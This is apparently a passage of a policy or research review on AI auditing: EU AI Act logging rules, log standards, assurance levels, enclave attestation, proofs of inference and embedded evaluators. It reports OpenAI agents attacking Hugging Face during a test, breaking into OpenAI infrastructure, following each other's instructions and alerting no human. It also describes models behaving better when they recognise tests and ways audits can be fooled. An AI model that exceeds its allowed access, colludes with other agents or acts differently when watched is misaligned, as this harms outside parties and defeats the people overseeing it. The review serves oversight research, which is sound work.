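| 72 | Collect and review experience from the system's use, following a written plan | 10 years for the plan, which is part of the technical documentation |

Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must cover events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system, and the provider decides which events qualify. The Act does not require the recruitment agent's log to include the model version or the permission the agent relied on, and Articles 12 and 19 do not require logs to be tamper-evident.

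The retention periods also differ. For ten years, authorities can see how the provider designed the recruitment agent, but the provider may delete the record of the rejection after six months. If the applicant had complained in October instead of June, the provider might already have lawfully deleted it. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for the employer, which may hold the logs if it runs the agent itself. The Commission can order some companies to retain data, but only data they still have.

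Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the dates moved mainly because the technical standards were late, and companies would have had to show compliance without them.

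Article 72's monitoring duty has not been postponed, but the Act's rules defining which systems are high-risk have been, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Many systems will remain exempt after these dates. If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, the duties don't apply until its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the logging duties would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

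### The standards that should fill in the details

Article 12 specifies little about what a log must contain, so much depends on technical standards. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one fits it into the Act's legal framework. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already labels the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists its European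 version as a final draft.

The European bodies plan to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and their version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. That would leave companies about six months before the first deadline, minus the time the Commission needs to cite the standards. The schedule may slip again. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists a due date of February 2025 for that standard's comment stage, which began about 15 months late, in May 2026.

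An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), shows what companies can expect. A log entry can include a timestamp, the source, a code for the event type, the data itself and a measure of severity. Events that may trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of bias and human interventions. Entries should follow the order of events where possible. That would have saved the investigators at OpenAI much of the work of reconstructing times.

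The draft lets each company choose which events to log based on its own assessment of risk, so two companies with similar products could keep very different logs. Its model data structure is only an example, so a regulator may face a different format at each company. However, the technical documentation must specify the data structures that the log uses, so the regulator's engineers could write a program to read the log without asking the company to interpret it.

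People outside the process have to pay to read the rules. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft of prEN 18229-1 from €90.50. That is a small sum for a company but an obstacle for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the log should contain.

### Formats already in use or proposed

Evaluators already share a log format for tests. Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records the settings of each test run, the messages and tool calls, the scores and any errors. The institute, METR and Apollo Research all use it. A regulator can open the files without the company's help because the viewer and its code are public. But an Inspect log covers a test, so it cannot show what the system did for customers. It also identifies the model by name, and a company can change the model behind that name.

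OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software companies use to monitor their products, has defined common names for details in the records of live AI systems, such as which model was used and which tool it called. A regulator could read these records with ordinary software, but would first have to get them from the company.

OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), from the US standards agency NIST, makes security paperwork machine-readable. An OSCAL file can list the protections a system should have, how the owner has implemented each one and what assessors found. Some cloud companies use it when they apply to FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. A regulator's software can quickly find required protections that the company hasn't described, but can't check whether its descriptions are true. OSCAL also covers the security around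 an AI system much better than the model's behaviour.

Audit cards describe the audit itself. Leon Staufer and colleagues, who proposed them in *Audit Cards* (2025), want auditors to disclose who they are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports they studied omitted important details such as conflicts of interest and the level of access. Regulators can read an audit card without special software, but no law requires auditors to write one. Kim and colleagues offer a similar template for assurance reports and have tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing.

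Incident reports are also becoming more uniform. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 items that governments can adapt. In September the Commission published a draft template for the serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems will have to report. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies write these reports for regulators, so regulators can read them without help. But a report contains only the company's account of the incident, and checking it requires the logs.

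### Privacy, cost and logging for show

Logs can expose private information about the people they are supposed to protect. The recruitment agent's log would cover thousands of applicants, and a chatbot's log may contain medical or legal secrets. For this reason, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way to EU data protection law where the two conflict. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping names and messages in a separate, better protected store and putting only references and hashes in the log. They can then delete a person's data without breaking the hash chain. They must also mix a secret random value into the hashes, because otherwise anyone could identify a phone number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results.

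These measures make oversight harder, because an inspector can't examine a CV that the company has deleted. Checks for discrimination are especially difficult. The Digital Omnibus lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An inspector who arrives later may not be able to repeat the check.

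The objection about storage cost is weaker for structured entries than for full transcripts. An entry like the one above takes up less than 2 kilobytes. A service that performs a million actions a day would produce at most 366 gigabytes in six months, which costs about $7 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage. If the service also kept a 5-megabyte transcript for each of a million daily runs, six months of transcripts would cost about $18,000 a month. Keeping a random 1% of the transcripts would cost about $180 a month and still capture, on average, one case a day of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down.

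The most serious objection is that companies will keep logs just to impress auditors. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and a company can work hard on records that look good to an auditor without making its system any safer. For example, it could fill a log with millions of trivial events. Honest companies may also log the wrong things because, according to the draft standard, developers can't fully know what matters until a system is running.

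Financial auditors check for missing entries by taking a document from outside the company, such as a supplier's invoice, and looking for it in the accounts. An inspector could do the same with rejection emails collected from applicants, asking the company for the matching log entries, the instructions in force at the time and the test results for that version of the system. If the inspector picks 59 emails at random and finds an entry for every one, they can be 95% confident that the log is missing less than about 5% of such rejections. The method works only for actions that leave a trace outside the company, so it would not reveal an agent that copied applicants' files to another of the company's servers without logging it.

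## How outsiders can check evidence without taking the company's word

The rejection emails are useful to an inspector because people outside the company have copies it can't rewrite. Most evidence about an AI system has no outside copy. The company runs the model on its own servers, passes on the auditor's questions and sends back the answers, so a dishonest company could interfere at any of these points. An honest company can also mislead an auditor by accident, for instance by connecting them to last month's version of the model.

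An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the company has three questions to answer:

- Is the tested model the one that customers use? Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways for a provider to save money by running something cheaper than it advertises, such as a smaller model at busy times or a more heavily compressed version of the weights. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text they receive.
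- Are the answers and records genuine? In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors who saw only a model's predictions could not tell when the developer had swapped in the response to a different input. Hash-chained logs reveal later edits, but not entries that were false from the start.
- Does the system behave the same way when nobody is testing it? Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software recognised emissions tests.

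### What the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade an audit by how much its conclusion depends on the company's honesty. The similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only what an evaluator can do with a model and learn about it.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
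|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system and some internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
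| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, and that well-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

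The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because audits below AAL-3 can find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, an auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but the company could still have another model that can. At AAL-2, an auditor would notice if the company had published only its most favourable test results, but would probably miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 auditor keeps accounts of the company's computing power, so a large hidden run would leave a gap in them.

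AAL-4 is for a company or country that would take any opportunity to cheat. Auditors would even take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, only AAL-1 existed in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their dates for both levels assume that large investments begin soon, which they also call for. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

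### Checking which model is running

Suppose an auditor has tested a model and wants to know, three months later, whether the company is still running it. Attestation can help if the company runs the model in a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement about what it has loaded, and the auditor compares this with what they tested. A check of this kind, built on the mechanism that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe, would work as follows:

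1. During the test, the auditor records a hash of the weights and a hash of the software that runs them.
2. When the company starts the deployed model, the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and that software hashes the weights.
3. The auditor sends the enclave a random number and asks for a report.
4. The chip puts the hashes and the random number into a report and signs it. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
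5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those from the test.

If the company has changed a single weight, the hashes won't match. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report. The report also contains a temporary encryption key that only this enclave can use, so the company can't present a report from one machine and answer from another.

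A matching software hash is useful only if someone knows what the software does. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it, work out the expected hash and expose a mismatch. The private chat system in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) uses a similar check, but its developers publish the expected hash themselves, so a user who can't rebuild the software has to trust them.

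The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the certification keys and keeps the chip's lowest-level code secret. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. This holds only if the chips have no exploitable flaws, and researchers have found several kinds of flaw in earlier enclaves. The risk is greater if the company under audit owns the data centre and can work on the machines undisturbed.

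Even a perfect match on the weights leaves much of a system unchecked. The recruitment agent from the earlier example could change in any of these ways after its audit, and the hash of its weights would stay the same:

| Change after the test | Possible effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The agent favours recent graduates and rejects older applicants | A hash of the instructions |
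| An added tool | The agent can email applicants without a person's approval | A hash of the list of tools and permissions |
| A different filter | Insulting messages reach applicants | A hash of the filter |
| Less time to reason | The agent makes more mistakes on unusual CVs | A hash of the settings |
| An updated database | The agent applies the wrong job requirements | A record of what the agent read |
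| Another model for some customers | Some applicants get a system that nobody tested | A fresh report for each connection |

As one remedy, Song proposes hashing the whole configuration into a single commitment that covers the weights, their number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. But correcting a typo in the instructions changes a hash as completely as deleting a safety rule does. If a company edits its instructions every day, an auditor will see a mismatch every day and must read each new version to know whether the change matters. A hash of the tool list also can't show that a website the agent uses has changed.

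Without an enclave, auditors can compare the deployed model's behaviour with the tested model's. Brundage's AAL-2 includes statistical signatures for this purpose. More precise methods, such as *DiFR* (2025), rerun the computation and compare the results. Song points out that these methods need the weights, the full input and the random numbers the model used, which a customer never has. An auditor with white-box access could have all of them.

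### Keeping both the model and the tests secret

An auditor's test questions stop being useful once the company has seen them, because the company can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. An auditor who asks questions through the company's API reveals them to the company. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but then the company would have to hand over the model's weights.

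An enclave can protect both the company's weights and the auditor's questions. Both parties check the enclave's attestation, then send in their data encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion weights, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. Each side first published a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the actual material. Both sides then read and approved the code, and an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip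 widely used for AI, ran it in Microsoft's cloud.

With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could go through the procedure together, but not that either would trust it with a real secret. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting real confidential material. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Charnock and colleagues add that the method needed all parties online at the same time.

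Google DeepMind took that step in August 2026, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model with secret weights, running on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, used questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

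Both sides also had to protect their code. A company's program for running its model may contain trade secrets, but an auditor can't safely approve the program without reading it, because it might copy the questions and send them out. The 2026 design lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google didn't fully meet this condition because rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted some code it couldn't inspect.

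Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not independently rebuild every part of the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all of this and say that future work will address it. The pilot made it much harder for Google to see the questions, but AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing a cloud and a verification service that the company doesn't own.

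An H100 enclave slows the work by less than 5%, so computing speed is a smaller obstacle than the time it takes to negotiate contracts and review code. Larger models need many chips, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can convince a friend who can't tell red from green that a red ball and a green ball are different colours, without revealing which is red. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times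 in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies the idea to AI. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, the company can then supply a proof that the reply came from the committed model. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

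Such proofs rely on a property of polynomials, which are expressions like x³ + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. The company's software translates the model's computation into claims that certain pairs of polynomials are equal. A checker can therefore test each claim by comparing the pair at a single random point. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the checker draws such points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. If the degree were a million, a false claim would pass with a probability of at most 10⁶ / 2¹²⁴, or about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. A complete proof combines many checks of this kind.

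Producing these proofs now takes much less computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described them as infeasible for large models. By November, there were measurements for a model with 400 billion weights. The table counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| System | Model | Measured time to produce a proof | Compared with ordinary running | Hides the weights |
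|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per pass through the model | Not comparable | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times as long | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 16 billion in use per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 71 to 93 times as long | Yes |

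The figure for zkLLM comes from *DiFR*. FlashProve is Anthropic's system. The figure for its speed comes from Solberg, who has a competing system, and the comparison with ordinary running comes from Song. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the 1,024. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but it is not zero-knowledge, so a recipient could work out the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

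Proving every reply would multiply a company's computing bill, but an auditor needs only a sample. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. If the auditor picks 300 replies at random, the chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 300 such proofs would cost about $19. The company must record a hash of every reply before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could replace those from the cheaper model.

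These systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one companies normally run, which is a more serious problem than cost. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so the result is always the same. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. If the mismatches were independent, ten tokens in a row would match only 23% of the time. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and an auditor would have to test that version too.

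Song leaves the commercial model unchanged and proves only random samples of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof takes 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced complete proofs of this kind only for small models.

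*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method that checks samples. On a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove it. But the checker receives some of the model's weights with each proof, so a company with secret weights might refuse.

This kind of proof doesn't show that a reply is safe or true. Like a hash chain, it also can't reveal omissions, so a company could provide proofs for 1,000 harmless replies and leave out the harmful one.

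### Models that recognise tests

Attestation and proofs can establish that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that it would have answered the same way outside a test. A model can respond differently when a situation looks artificial, and hashes won't show this because its weights, instructions and tools are the same in both cases.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, described conversations in which the model wrote to its testers that it thought they were testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Its good results may therefore have depended partly on this recognition.

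A model's remarks about being tested are an imperfect measure, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. A system card is also the company's own account. To repeat the experiment on the model's internal activity, an auditor needs white-box access and a reliable way to find the relevant signals.

Test recognition also undermines the calculations about sample size. If the model recognises 90% of an auditor's 30,000 queries as tests and behaves well in all of them, only 3,000 are informative, and the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises every query, adding more doesn't help. The auditor usually doesn't know how many queries the model recognises, so the true margin of error is unknown.

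Mutual secrecy keeps the company from training the model on the auditor's questions, but the model still receives them during the test and may detect that they look unusual. Questions based on real conversations are harder to tell apart from ordinary use, but auditors then need access to private data or permission from the users.

Auditors can also look for the behaviour in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. At AAL-3, they would monitor deployed systems continuously and could compare how often a problem appears in use with how often it appears in their tests. A large difference would be a warning sign, although it might also mean that the test questions were unlike what customers ask. Because this monitoring takes place after deployment, a regulator can't use it to judge whether a new model is safe to release.

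## Evaluators working inside AI companies, and their independence

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can study a model in ordinary use before customers receive it, because the company's own staff often use it first. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access of this kind (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models.

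### How embedding differs from other checks

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but has access close to an employee's. Testing only a finished model misses much of what can go wrong earlier. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage the training of its successor while the company is still using it internally. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents run. An embedded evaluator can read the records of internal use and ask engineers how they respond to alarms.

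Internal auditors can also evaluate AI systems from inside the company, but the company employs them, sets their priorities and decides whether anyone outside reads their findings. An embedded evaluator works for another organization and should be able to publish their findings. They are less independent if the company pays that organization and edits the reports.

In his pledge, Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Government inspectors have a legal right to be on site, however, so a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

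### The agreements since September 2026

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, although it argued in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet. What the evaluators may see and must report is also unsettled, because no standard covers either.

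In October, a team from METR followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as employee-like and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

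METR already knew the company well. In early 2026, METR had run a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has also tested companies' systems for monitoring their agents.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, earlier versions of a model and conversations with staff. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors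 or evaluators. It did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further.

The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

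Other companies have made less specific commitments. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites public calls for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as from Amodei and Altman.

### What the limits cost the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came before these agreements, but the three researchers worked much like embedded evaluators. Their report describes each restriction in enough detail to show how it affected the findings.

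Time was the most obvious restriction. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read, and many of the transcripts were several times longer. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read three or four of the shorter ones in full. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on AI analysis and checked what they could. To save time, they limited some scans to 10 to 30 transcripts.

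They also at first mistook "PHASEONE", an important word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in a project. They learned only on an unplanned third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work.

The extra visits also let them test whether the data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both sets of data, so this check would not reveal anything missing from both.

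The transcripts came from agents that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. The investigators had no comparable set of transcripts from the rest, so they could describe the reasons agents gave for joining in but had little basis for explaining why others did not.

The evaluators could not pursue some leads because they fell outside the agreed questions. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's instructions. Knowing how the behaviour arose in training would be useful for preventing a repeat, but that question was out of scope.

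The agreed dates also weakened the evidence for questions within the investigation's scope. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure and might have been able to edit or delete messages before they were copied. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that this materially changed the records, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

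About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from experimenting on the model. They could otherwise have given it the same task without a message board, or a solvable version of the task, to see whether it still cheated. Their account of the agents' motives therefore depends heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

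The investigators analysed that reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents. It often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading without questioning it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they could not rule this out. Using another developer's model would have avoided having a participant as the analyst, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process confidential transcripts.

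The redactions mainly limited what readers could verify. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The public version also omits some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made some changes in response.

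The central findings were still unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, many had recognised that this was out of bounds, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The public got a good account of what the agents did, but because of the restrictions it got a weaker account of why they did it and no independent view on whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

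### Money, questions and conflicts of interest

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets five minimum conditions and cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to codify such conditions. Current practice only partly meets each one.

| Condition in the letter | Where practice meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no fee for independent assessments | Accenture is a major user of Anthropic's products |
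| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree in public | Anthropic has three and OpenAI four; METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic | OpenAI's evaluators work on different topics, so they may rarely check each other's conclusions |
| Public findings and evidence, with redactions limited in time and purpose | METR can disclose that a company has made redactions | Anthropic and OpenAI have had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's reports |
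| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has raised about $71 million | The company decides whether to invite the evaluator back |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic | OpenAI selects resources for each assessment |

Whether the Accenture agreement involves a financial conflict depends on how the term is defined. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has significant other business with the company it evaluates. The letter rules out such business. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture might meet those criteria, since it could survive the loss of one client. But the managers responsible for a billion-dollar contract might still hesitate to upset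 Anthropic.

Under the letter, payment by the company is a conflict of interest only if it depends on the findings. Companies also pay their financial auditors. But payment comes close to depending on the findings when the company can decline to renew the contract, because an evaluator who reports bad news may lose the next one. A pooled fund would weaken the link between findings and payment if companies had to contribute and someone else chose the evaluators.

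METR avoids fees but still depends on AI companies in other ways. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which gives it some security, but it can't use that money to buy access to unreleased models.

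Who chooses the questions matters as much as who provides the funding, and Bogen counts control over the questions among the tests of independence. In the Hugging Face investigation, the two sides negotiated the questions. The November agreement lets METR set its own priorities, but only within one training run and with the access and resources agreed in advance.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this design. It will examine four claims:

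- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A specific claim gives the evaluator something definite to test and makes it harder for a company to reinterpret its position after an unwelcome result. But a company might not make a claim about its most serious problem. Apollo can report questions it was unable to assess, which helps with gaps inside the four claims but less with risks that nobody wrote down.

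Personal relationships can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

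METR's published work is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI carrying out AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Evaluators with friends at Anthropic were evidently able to criticise the company in public. But readers see only the criticisms METR chose to make, so they can't tell whether an evaluator with no ties would have been harsher. Gyges's objections about staffing and revocable authority would also apply to an evaluator with no social ties.

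### The dispute over publication

In October 2026, Reuters reported on OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to control what evaluators publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic responded by acknowledging that it approves reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. A Ukrainian news site's account of the Reuters story, *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, lists two further measures under consideration: having company staff supervise evaluators at work, and forbidding evaluators to work for several competing companies at once.

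A right to approve an evaluator's report gives a company more control than a right to redact it, because the company could prevent publication altogether. Redaction removes only particular passages, and the evaluator may be able to say that the company removed them.

The companies' concern about leaks has some basis. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Researchers reply that what companies regard as a trade secret is often the same information that reveals a risk.

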